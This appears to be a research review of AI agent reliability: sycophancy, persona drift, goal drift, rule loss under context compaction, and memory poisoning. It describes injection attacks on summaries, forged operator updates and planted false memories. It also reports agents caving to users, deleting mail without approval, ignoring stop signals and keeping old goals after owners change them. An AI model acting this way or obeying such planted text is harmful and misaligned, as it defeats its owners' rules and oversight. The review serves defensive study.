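Sellers can also attack each other. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which text on a web page made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and disparage competitors' products. As more sellers used the method, the assistants recommended all of the products less often.

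### Giving way to a user who insists

Very little pressure is needed to produce sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's view at the expense of the truth. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answer in 4–11% of cases. When the user asserted something false, the models abandoned 13–27.5% of their initially correct judgements.

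Real users can keep arguing for much longer. In *SPINE* (2026), by Tang, Wei and colleagues, a second model played a confidently mistaken user who made a new argument after every reply, for up to 25 turns. The opening questions assumed a false fact in one set of 100 conversations and a stereotype in another. A model "collapsed" if it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own words.

| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
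|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include between 2% and 8% of cases in which the model didn't give the correct answer at the start. Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its result. Even so, a test that stopped after five turns would have missed many of the failures. DeepSeek's collapse rate after five turns was 50% with the adaptive user and 20% with a fixed script.

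The model's position weakened after 44.3% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20.0% of those that used appeals to logic, even though most of the logical appeals were fallacies too. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so this comparison doesn't show that the type of appeal caused the difference.

Tang and colleagues found that models that gave in still had the right answer in their written reasoning in 50–89% of the cases they could examine, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek agreed at the twelfth turn, although its reasoning described agreeing as a lie. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports the same pattern in other tests. If this pattern is common, software that compares the reasoning with the reply could catch many of these failures. But *Talked Out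 of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that also process images, found that the reasoning and the answer nearly always became wrong together, so such a check would rarely catch failures in those models.

### Drift of character in long conversations

A conversation can change a model's general behaviour as well as its answer to one question. A model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its training text, and developers then train it to play one character, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions looked for this character in the activations of three open models. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

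The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, while answering the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations for each role and for the model's ordinary answers. The assistant axis is the difference:

v = (average for ordinary answers) − (average over all roles)

A model behaves like its usual self when its activations lie far along v. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to the assistant end of this axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. The latest message predicted a model's position on the axis well, but not the change from its previous reply. So the drift appears to depend more on the kind of message the model has just received than on the gradual effect of earlier messages.

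In a separate test on one of the models, Qwen 3 32B, the further a reply was from the assistant end, the more harmful the answer to the next question tended to be, with a moderate correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance alone doesn't make a character harmful, since "angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues then set a floor under the model's position, a method they call activation capping. If h is the model's activations at some layer, τ the floor, and v has been scaled to length 1, the method replaces h as follows:

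h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along the axis. Suppose the floor is 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v, which raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same.

Capping was tested on 1,100 prompts that told a model to adopt a harmful character and then asked it a harmful question. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Without capping, such prompts had worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models. Even from the lowest of those rates, a 60% reduction would leave about one attempt in four succeeding. The best of many settings was also chosen using these same tests, so capping may work less well on new prompts. Only someone who runs the model can apply capping, so a company that rents access to a model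 can't use it. Keeping a model in character also doesn't guarantee sound judgement, because a model can overrate a paper while remaining fully in character as a polite assistant.

### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to disregard rhetoric. Li and colleagues tried a strict prompt that required concrete evidence for high scores and ruled out rewarding presentation for its own sake. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the effect of wording did not consistently shrink. Hwang and colleagues also found that much of the effect remained when the prompt included warnings.

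Another idea is to average the scores from several independent readings. Suppose each score is the sum of the paper's merit, a shift b caused by the wording, and random noise. Averaging n scores divides the typical size of the noise by √n but leaves b unchanged. Yang and colleagues already used several reviews per paper, and repeated reviews of the same paper typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.28 points, so nearly all of the 1.21-point gain came from the shift. Readings by different models should help more, because models have different weaknesses. But papers optimised against one reviewer also scored higher with others.

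An agent could also extract fixed fields before judging. If a shopping agent records "return rate: 10%" for both pairs of headphones, the wording about returns can no longer influence the choice. Yang and colleagues recommend something similar for peer review, scoring the science from the methods and results before considering the writing. This should work well for prices and measurements, but less well for a field such as "novelty", which a model has to fill in after reading the author's own account. Extraction also wouldn't catch a false sales figure. A structured format alone doesn't protect the agent either. Buecheler and colleagues tested Jev, a model built to output choices instead of text, and gave it the same product information as a structured object. The value of the best-seller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%, presumably because the object still contained the claim.

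A third possibility is to have a model rewrite the material in plain language and compare the scores of the two versions. A large gap would show that the wording affects the reviewer's score, but not which score is right, because toned-down versions of honest papers lose points too. The choice of rewriter also matters. When Li and colleagues asked two models to strengthen the same papers in all six ways at once, Opus 4.8's versions gained 0.38 points and GPT-5.5's only 0.03. It is therefore better to use the gap to flag a paper for human review than to correct its score.

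Developers can train a model directly to resist misleading cues. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to ordinary questions. They then added a misleading cue to each question, such as a user's preference for a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. A second version of the method trains the model's activations, rather than its answers, to match those from the original question. Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic, and the first did so without lowering its accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

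This training comes closest to the equation, because its training pairs are examples of d and d ⊕ δ. But someone must still decide which cues are irrelevant, and the model learns to keep its original answer whether or not that answer was right. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites experiments in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built for the purpose. The result is also still a trained tendency. A multiple-choice question with one misleading hint is a much easier test than 25 turns of argument.

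### Does resisting persuasion also mean resisting correction?

The simulated user in Tang and colleagues' test is always wrong, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. Such a model would be useless as an assistant, because real users are often right when they object. Olmo3-7b-Base, a small model without assistant training, behaved somewhat like this. It collapsed in only 8% of the conversations about stereotypes, largely because it kept repeating the same reply.

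The usual answer is that a model should respond to evidence and ignore pressure that carries none. Experiments can at least partly separate the two. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no new information made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones, so ignoring such challenges would not have made those models less accurate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) suggests also checking whether a model gives up a confident answer less readily than a guess, as it should if it weighs evidence. When a user proposed a different answer, Qwen2.5 Instruct showed this pattern, but several other models gave in about equally often regardless of their initial confidence.

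Natangelo would require a model that changes its position to say so and to give its reasons and any new evidence. The office assistant could follow this rule, and its employer could check the reasons afterwards. The rule would not prevent every mistake, because a model can invent a reason for giving in.

Protecting the assistant's judgement is harder when the only evidence is someone's word. If an employee insists that a supplier has passed a safety inspection, the statement is both pressure and evidence, and repeating it firmly does little to show that it is true. The assistant can settle the matter only by checking a source that neither the employee nor the supplier controls, such as the inspector's register. If no such source exists, it can attribute the claim to the employee and leave the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

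## Does an agent keep its goal and its rules through long work?

Even if the office assistant weighs evidence well, a month of work gives it many chances to stray from what its employer asked for. As the context fills with emails and tool results, the original instructions make up less and less of it. Eventually the harness has to shorten the context, and it may leave out some of the instructions.

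An agent can stop acting on a goal that is still in its context (goal drift), or carry on without a rule that compaction has removed (rule loss). *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) makes a related distinction between drift where the goal is missing from later contexts and drift where it is present but the model no longer connects it with the right object. These failures need different repairs, but a single drift score can't show which one occurred. In tests so far, recent models mostly keep to a goal that is still in their context, and rule loss looks like the more serious weakness.

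### Pressure to abandon a visible goal

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested goal drift in a simulated investment firm. The model plays a portfolio manager with a stated goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each simulated quarter, it sees new share prices and decides what to buy and sell. It also receives news of rival funds doing better and emails from stakeholders who want higher profits, but these messages contain no instruction to change its goal. Once it starts buying the wrong shares, it also receives articles praising the fund's strategy.

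To score drift, the researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure. Let φ₀ be the share of its budget that the agent spends on goal-aligned stocks without pressure, and φ₁ the share under pressure. Then

drift = φ₀ − φ₁

or zero if the agent did better under pressure. For an agent that goes from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The comparison keeps ordinary bad investing from counting as drift.

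The study tested four models from 2024, and all of them drifted to some degree. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal and to ignore the other one reduced drift in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

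Agents also drifted when they had to pursue a temporary goal first, such as making money before returning to the goal of low emissions. The longer the temporary phase, the more they drifted. Part of this drift was inaction, as agents failed to sell the shares they had bought for the temporary goal. The researchers found signs that agents increasingly copied the pattern of their earlier actions as the context grew.

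### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models do much better under the same pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports that every 2025 model tested showed essentially no drift over 30 steps, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, put its history into the newer models' contexts, and let each continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure when they started fresh, continued the drift and usually made it worse. Models that reason at length before acting generally did better, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal but failed to restore the portfolio. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

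In a version with a temporary goal, many models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. An office assistant could fail in the same way if an earlier agent had shared a folder of contracts with an outsider. Its replacement might share nothing new but leave the outsider's access in place.

Training a model to rank its instructions correctly doesn't seem to be enough to prevent drift. Menon and colleagues tested how models rank instructions by giving them one goal in the system message, where the operator sets an agent's basic instructions, and the opposite goal in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system message. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, but was among the models that inherited drift most readily. The Gemini models usually followed the user, yet they had resisted drift better than Qwen in several tests.

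The evidence is narrow, since the pressure test used a single GPT-4o-mini history. The researchers also tried a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Their preliminary results there suggest that inheritance depends heavily on the setting. (Many people would prefer an agent that drifted there, but the score measures only adherence to the assigned goal.)

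Harnesses sometimes switch models mid-task, for example to save money. These results suggest giving the new model the goal and the current state of the work, but not the full record of how the old model behaved. The new model would then have less of a pattern to copy, though it would also lose the reasons for earlier decisions.

### Prohibitions in a growing context

Models can similarly stop following rules that are still in the context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave twelve models eight formatting rules near the start of a debugging conversation. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and the other five forbade something, such as bullet points.

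One of the models, Mistral Large 3, obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth. It included the incident number every time, so anyone checking only for that number would have missed the problem. Three of the four models for which Gamage tracked each rule separately followed prohibitions less reliably than requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke any rule.

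The amount of text mattered more than the number of turns. In one arm of the experiment, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, totaling roughly 10,000 tokens. An outsider who can register tools with an agent might therefore weaken its prohibitions without writing any malicious instructions.

Repeating the rules before their effect faded restored compliance. Gamage proposes that operators use a "safe turn depth" to decide when to repeat them, but defines it as the point where compliance falls to 50%, which is far too late for a rule about contracts. It is also unknown whether compliance with a rule such as "never reveal a password" fades at the same rate as compliance with a rule about bullet points. Models may have followed the rules less closely because the rules were in a file instead of the system message.

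### How compaction removes a rule

Compaction goes further and can remove the rule from the context. When the context reaches a set length, the harness asks a model to summarise the work so far, then discards the old text and continues from the summary. Many coding agents do this when the context is 90–95% full, but some developers recommend doing it much earlier, because models work less accurately with long contexts. A summary written to help the agent continue will naturally cover what it has done and what it should do next. A prohibition is neither, so the summariser can leave it out and still produce a coherent account of the task.

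In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent broke an instruction from Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted her real one, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

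In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. They told the agent to suggest email deletions but not carry them out, let the context grow past 100,000 tokens, compacted it into a summary, and sent a short message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the original instruction.

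Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One likely reason deletions still occurred is that a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam, so the agent had a plan that contradicted the repeated rule.

### The same request before and after compaction

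*Governance Decay*, by Chen (2026), tested whether agents lose their rules, using several kinds of rule. In a typical scenario, the agent starts with a rule that it may email only company addresses. It does some ordinary work, and then someone asks it to email an outsider. Software checks whether the agent's tool call breaks the rule, so the main result doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

The main experiment had 1,323 episodes, covering seven models, nine tasks and seven conditions, with three repetitions of each combination. With the full context, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, 30% of episodes ended in a violation, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. When Chen gave the models no rule at all, they did the forbidden thing in 47% of episodes, so compaction had undone much of the rule's effect.

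Chen also sorted compacted contexts by whether they still contained the rule. None of the 90 episodes where the rule survived ended in a violation, compared with 38% of the 315 where it was missing. These counts cover five of the models and include runs in which an attacker tried to have the rule removed. With one summary that lacked the rule, GLM-5.1 had broken it 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into that summary, violations returned to zero, which is good evidence that the missing rule caused them.

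How often the agent broke rules depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. In a separate set of episodes, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of those where it acted on its own summaries and 53% of those where it acted on DeepSeek's. A company that picks a model that reliably follows rules for its agent, but a cheaper one to write the summaries, could lose much of the benefit of the first model.

Violations rose most for company-specific rules such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 for general safety norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models have learned many of these norms in training and often follow them without a reminder, but training could not have taught them that a particular company forbids sending out contracts.

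The rule's position in the context was decisive too. Many harnesses keep the system message unchanged and summarise only what comes after it. In a test with three models and the five company-specific rules, Chen put the same rule in different places:

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message, which the harness preserved | 0 points |
| Standing instruction from the user | 50 points |
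| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

The company can put its rule about contracts in the system message, but an employee who tells the assistant halfway through the morning not to email a certain client usually has no access to the system message.

### Attacks on the summary

Compaction also gives an attacker a way to remove a rule without arguing against it. Chen planted a note in a document with an instruction to leave the "deprecated compliance preamble" out of any summary of the conversation. GLM-5.1, which had kept every rule through ordinary compaction, then broke rules in 22% of episodes.

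Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected by that note. Chen then tried several other wordings on the company-specific rules, and one that asked the summariser to drop policy notes to save space led to violations in 65% of episodes. As with other prompt injections, resisting one fixed attack proved little. (The same opening can let false content into an agent's memory.)

Filters that look for forbidden requests may miss such an attack, because the planted text does not have to mention the forbidden action. The attacker can use it to remove the rule, and an ordinary request hours later can then lead the agent to take that action.

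### Good scores with missing rules

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction often doesn't make agents worse at their work, even though it removes so much. They ran agents on long research and programming tasks and varied how early the harness compacted the context. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can both handle about a million tokens. However, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller limit, scored about 0.60 with late compaction on one benchmark and 0.38 with early compaction.

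In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks, an agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch. The instructions contain three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary from the first compaction omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules. By the tenth compaction, the average was 1.93, and by the thirtieth it was 2.65, even though the harness's instructions explicitly required summaries to keep the user's constraints. The models differed greatly: Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.51 rules, and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.73.

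An agent can lose its rules and still score well because its progress is saved in its files. It can reopen its code and see what remains to be done, but the rules against cheating were only in its context. A benchmark that tests whether the finished program works will not detect that loss.

Real conversations between programmers and coding agents showed the same pattern. In 44 sessions, 19% of the 269 instructions users gave were missing from the next summary. The summaries left out 6% of the descriptions of what to build, compared with 36% to 37% of both the instructions about how to work and those about what to leave alone.

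Agents began to cheat on ProgramBench before the first compaction, so rules missing from the summaries did not explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead agents to omit the rules, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it in a summary.

### Why the published figures differ

Estimates of rule loss range from a fifth of the rules to nearly all of them. Part of the reason is that some studies count missing rules and others count forbidden actions. The two are related by

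P(violation) = P(rule lost) × P(violation, if lost) + P(rule kept) × P(violation, if kept)

In Chen's sample of 405 compacted contexts, 315 (78%) had lost the rule. Of those, 38% led to a violation, and none of the others did, so the overall violation rate was about 30%.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Rules kept in the summary of a long history | 17% on average |
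| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules kept when each round halves the text | 53% after one round, 10% after five |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | Rules missing from the first summary | About 31% |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | User instructions missing from the next summary | 19% |
| Chen | Forbidden actions after one compaction | 30% |
| Ying and colleagues | Forbidden actions after deliberate removal of the rules | 55%, 62% and 87% |

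Wang and colleagues' figure is low partly because their test was hard. They usually stated the rule once, at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens, and many of these histories were separate conversations joined together. Their average also includes two simple methods that write no summary and kept almost none of the rules. With histories of only 10,000 tokens, retention reached roughly 90% on one dataset.

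*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress 20 real agent configuration files to half their length, five times in a row. Only 10% of the rules survived. The fall is steep because the compression was repeated. Five halvings leave about 3% of the text, so the rules survived at a higher rate than the average line. That is still too few for a company that needs all of them, but an agent whose harness compacts less drastically should lose fewer.

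In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed agents' rules on purpose and watched what the agents did next, so the study does not measure how often rules disappear. In one task, an agent prepares to return a faulty service to an earlier version but must wait for a manager's approval before doing so. Without that rule, agents often went ahead. Across six kinds of work, agents took a forbidden action in 55% of runs when the rules were missing and such an action was available, compared with 9% when the rules were intact.

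In ten further kinds of work, the violation rates were 62% without the rules and 0% with them. The 87% comes from four of those ten, which the researchers selected because they had produced many violations. When compaction left the rules in the summary, no agent in those four took a forbidden action. But agents can still break a rule they can see, as the 9% in the earlier experiment shows.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

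A summariser may leave out a rule, so the harness can preserve the rules itself, a method Chen calls constraint pinning. The harness copies the rules into a separate store and adds them word for word to the new context after each compaction. It also checks that the new context contains them.

With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule after ordinary compaction or under Chen's fixed attacks. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a history of 10,000 tokens. A hundred rules of that length would take up about 4,700 tokens, which is more noticeable but still manageable for many agents. Pinning also didn't make the models overcautious. In a separate test, they completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was unpinned in the full context.

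Pinning works only if the harness can identify the rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any rule it found to a list. This kept more than 90% of the rules in all three settings. The small model reads only user messages, so a planted email can't add a rule to the list, but the harness will also miss any rule that arrives in a company document.

Zerhoudi and colleagues instead sort every line of an agent's stored knowledge into one of five types: safety rules, procedures, facts, preferences and past events. Their system keeps the rules and procedures unchanged and compresses the rest. If the rules and procedures don't fit in the available space, it reports a failure instead of silently dropping some. It preserved 96% of the safety rules over five rounds of compaction.

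Rules are hardest to recognise when they look like facts. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no "must" or "never", but a medical agent has to treat it as a prohibition. When asked to classify safety rules phrased as plain statements, a model recognised 62% of them. It recognised 90% when asked whether removing the line could make some action unsafe.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checks the summary before the agent uses it. The agent continues with its old context while another model writes the summary. A third model then checks that the summary contains everything the agent relied on in its next few steps. This catches many omissions, which caused about 90% of the compaction failures in the study. The check is less suited to prohibitions, because a rule about contracts may not matter in those few steps but become crucial a week later.

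Chen also reports a successful attack on pinning. A message in the recent part of the context posed as an operator update and claimed to replace the pinned rules, which raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rules as impossible to override from within the conversation reduced violations only to 10%. The model can't reliably distinguish a real update from a forged one when both arrive as text. Chen concludes that real updates need a separate channel that an attacker can't write to.

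Pinning keeps the rule in the context, but the model's obedience to it is still only a trained tendency. Gamage's results suggest that a prohibition may need repeating even between compactions. The company should still enforce the rule about contracts with a check in the harness.

### What should carry over between sessions

A new session is like an extreme compaction, because the agent starts with only what the harness gives it. To meet Natangelo's criterion of goal persistence, the harness has to save more than a description of the task. Ying and colleagues say it should keep a "persistent control state": what the agent has authority to do, what it must not do, when it must stop, and when it needs someone's confirmation.

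These items don't all belong in the same place. For the office assistant, a sensible arrangement would be:

| What carries over | Where to keep it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm prohibitions, such as the rule on contracts | The reference monitor's policy, with a copy in the system message | Administrators |
| The assigned goal and its limits | A protected record that the harness adds to every context | Whoever assigned the task |
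| An employee's standing instructions | A list giving the author, scope and expiry date of each | That employee, within company rules |
| Approvals already given | A log that the harness writes | Nobody, though approvals can expire |
| Progress, drafts and findings | Ordinary files and summaries | The assistant |

The assistant should be able to read every row but write only to the last one. If it kept the rules in its own notes, it would rewrite them each time it tidied the notes, and a small change in wording could change a rule's meaning. "Ask before deleting" might become "asked about deleting", which sounds as if someone had already given permission.

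Rules need expiry dates and scopes because they also end. Wang and colleagues define a user's constraint as lasting until the user revises or revokes it, or until its scope runs out. If rules were only ever added to the list, the rule against deleting emails would remain there even after the employee had approved the deletions. The assistant would then have to ignore either the list or the employee.

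Approvals need the same care. If an employee lets the assistant send one draft contract to an outside lawyer, the log should record the specific document, recipient and day. A summary that shortened this to "may send contracts to the lawyer" would turn a one-time approval into a standing one.

### Persistence without resistance to correction

An agent that never gave up its goal would pass every drift test described here, but its owners couldn't correct it. Menon and colleagues point out that drift currently limits one kind of danger, since a model that can't keep a goal for long can't pursue a hidden one for long either. They warn that agents more resistant to drift may also be less willing to accept correction.

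One of their experiments shows how this can happen without any hidden goal. An agent spent 15 steps maximising profit. The researchers then edited its system message to make low emissions the goal, and kept the rest of the history. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt it, while the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 usually did.

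No one had announced the change in the conversation, so the agents may have missed it, but the result is the same for the owner. Copying its own past behavior can make an agent appear to resist outside pressure, but it can also keep the agent on its old instructions after its owner changes them. A high score on a drift test is therefore good news only if the agent also passes a test in which someone with authority changes the goal.

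What should decide the matter is who asked for the change. But the agent can't reliably judge that from text, as the forged operator update showed, so the harness has to do it. Suppose the company decides that the assistant may now send contracts to one outside law firm:

1. An administrator logs in to a settings page that the assistant can't write to, and enters the exception.
2. The harness checks that this person has authority over the rule, then updates both the reference monitor's policy and the pinned text.
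3. It records the old rule, the new rule, the time and the administrator's name.
4. It starts a fresh context with the new rule and the current state of the work, so that the assistant has less of its old behaviour to copy.

If a competitor sends an email announcing the same exception for a different firm, none of these steps happens. The email may still fool the model, but the reference monitor keeps applying the old policy.

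This arrangement favours keeping goals in records over training them into the model. An administrator can correct a record in a minute, and the change applies from the next context onwards. Changing a goal the model has learned requires retraining the model and testing whether that worked. General safety norms are a reasonable exception because companies seldom need to change them. Compaction also affected these norms much less in Chen's tests, because the models had learned them in training.

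It makes sense to let any employee pause the assistant but to require an administrator's login for loosening a rule. An assistant that obeys a forged order to pause loses some time, whereas one that obeys a forged permission may send a contract outside the company. However, an attacker could use false alarms to keep the assistant idle, and stopping halfway through moving a database can do damage, so the harness needs a safe stopping point for such tasks.

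A stop order should not depend on the model's memory either. In one of Ying and colleagues' scenarios, agents preparing a software release could still publish it after receiving a signal to stop. Across all conditions, they did so or committed some other violation in 22.5% of runs. The harness can enforce a stop order by refusing further tool calls, whatever the summary contains.

Authentication shows who made a change, but the change may still be unwise. An administrator may misunderstand the effect of an exception, and a thief with the administrator's password can enter one too. For the few rules whose failure would be very harmful, the company can require two people to approve any change that loosens them, and delay the change long enough for someone else to object.

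## How can an attacker plant false memories in an agent?

Protected records can keep an attacker away from an agent's goal and rules, but the agent still writes its own notes, and much of their content comes from strangers. A single email could put the false address for the company's lawyers, mentioned earlier, into the office assistant's notes. In recent experiments, planted text often got into agents' memory and changed what they did afterwards. How often this happened depended on the model and on how freely the harness saved and loaded memories.

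### Why one write can be enough

In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, says the effect of an ordinary prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, whereas a planted memory may come back weeks later in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, treats an agent's work as a series of sessions. Let M_t be the memory after session t, and x_t the user's request in that session. Before each session, the harness retrieves

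c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

where ρ is whatever method it uses to pick out memories. Suppose the assistant reads the competitor's email in session 1 and saves a false address. The email leaves the context when the session ends, and a filter on incoming text has no further chance to catch it. The address, however, is now part of M₁, and it stays in memory until someone removes it. Every later request gives ρ another chance to select it.

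The saved note also no longer looks like part of an email. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that agents treat retrieved memories as trusted knowledge, and that current systems have no robust way to track where each memory came from. The attack still works only if the agent saves something, the saved memory contains what the attacker wanted, and the harness retrieves it when it matters.

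### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues describe four routes by which content enters persistent memory. An attacker who wants the office assistant to accept a false address for the lawyers could try any of them:

- **Explicit command.** The email asks the assistant to remember the address, and the assistant saves it as told.
- **Standing policy.** The assistant's system message tells it to save anything useful. The email mentions the new address in passing, and the assistant decides that it is worth keeping.
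- **Compaction.** Some harnesses save a summary to persistent memory when the context fills up or a session ends. An attacker can repeat the address throughout a long document, because the summarising model tends to take repetition as a sign of importance. The document's length can also trigger the compaction while the planted text is still in the context.
- **Reusable procedure.** Some agents turn a finished task into instructions for next time. If a planted file leads the assistant to copy a contract to the false address during one task, that step may end up in the saved procedure.

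Only the first route requires a command. In the other three, the model chooses what to save, so an attacker can succeed with text that merely looks useful.

A saved procedure can do more harm than a false fact because the agent follows its steps directly. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, revises its procedures as it uses them. Dash and colleagues argue that these revisions would strengthen a planted step, since the agent treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed and builds later steps on it.

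### The same attacks on two agents

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, to measure how well these routes work. In each case, an agent does an ordinary task, such as summarising a file, using material that contains planted text. After the session, a language model judge checks the agent's memory for the attacker's message. A new session then begins with a related request, and the judge checks whether the agent's response reflects the false memory.

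The researchers tested OpenClaw and Hermes with their default settings. Both ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so differences between them come from the software around the model. In the table, "later influence" counts only the cases where the write succeeded.

| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later influence | Hermes: written | Hermes: later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to save | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
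| Command that takes effect when the user says "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Step planted in a saved procedure | Not supported | Not supported | 58% | 62% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

About 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% of attacks on Hermes succeeded from start to finish. These figures come from multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results.

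Hermes saves memories much more freely than OpenClaw. Its instructions set a low threshold for what to keep, and it starts condensing its memory at only 2,200 characters, a limit that planted text easily reaches. The difference matters most for plausible false facts, which OpenClaw seldom saved. Hermes also copies its stored memory into the system message at the start of every session, so a false note is in the model's context whatever the user asks. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. Saving freely and loading memory every session also help an agent with long tasks, because an agent that saves little and seldom retrieves its notes will forget useful information too.

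OpenClaw's 17% understates the risk over repeated sessions because the false note stays in memory. If the agent had an independent 17% chance of acting on the note in each related session, it would have about an 84% chance (1 − 0.83^10) of doing so at least once in ten sessions. The true figure should be lower because real sessions are not independent (if one search misses the note, similar searches probably will too), but it will still grow with use.

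The results might differ with another model. In the email, Slack and web browsing tests, the planted text also came in a labelled block, with an instruction for the agent to treat it as untrusted. An agent that fetches its own email may not get this warning.

### Why filters miss plausible false facts

Prompt injection filters look for text that gives the model orders. The first three attacks in the table are overt and usually contain such text, while the last three are covert and do not. Dash and colleagues tested four existing filters on both groups. The best, PromptArmor, uses a language model with 70 billion parameters to inspect the text. It caught 84% of the overt attacks but only 43% of the covert ones, with false alarms on 1% of harmless examples. PIGuard, a much smaller detector, caught 52% and 18%.

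Training on examples of memory poisoning helped only a little. PIGuard's detection rate for covert attacks rose to 47%, but it caught slightly fewer overt ones, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. An adapted version of PromptArmor caught no more covert attacks than the original.

In one test example, a document on network administration says that re-entering one's password at a certain website is standard procedure. Many genuine documents contain a sentence like this, and the only thing wrong with this one is that the site belongs to an attacker. A filter can't detect that from the wording. It would need a list of the sites the company uses.

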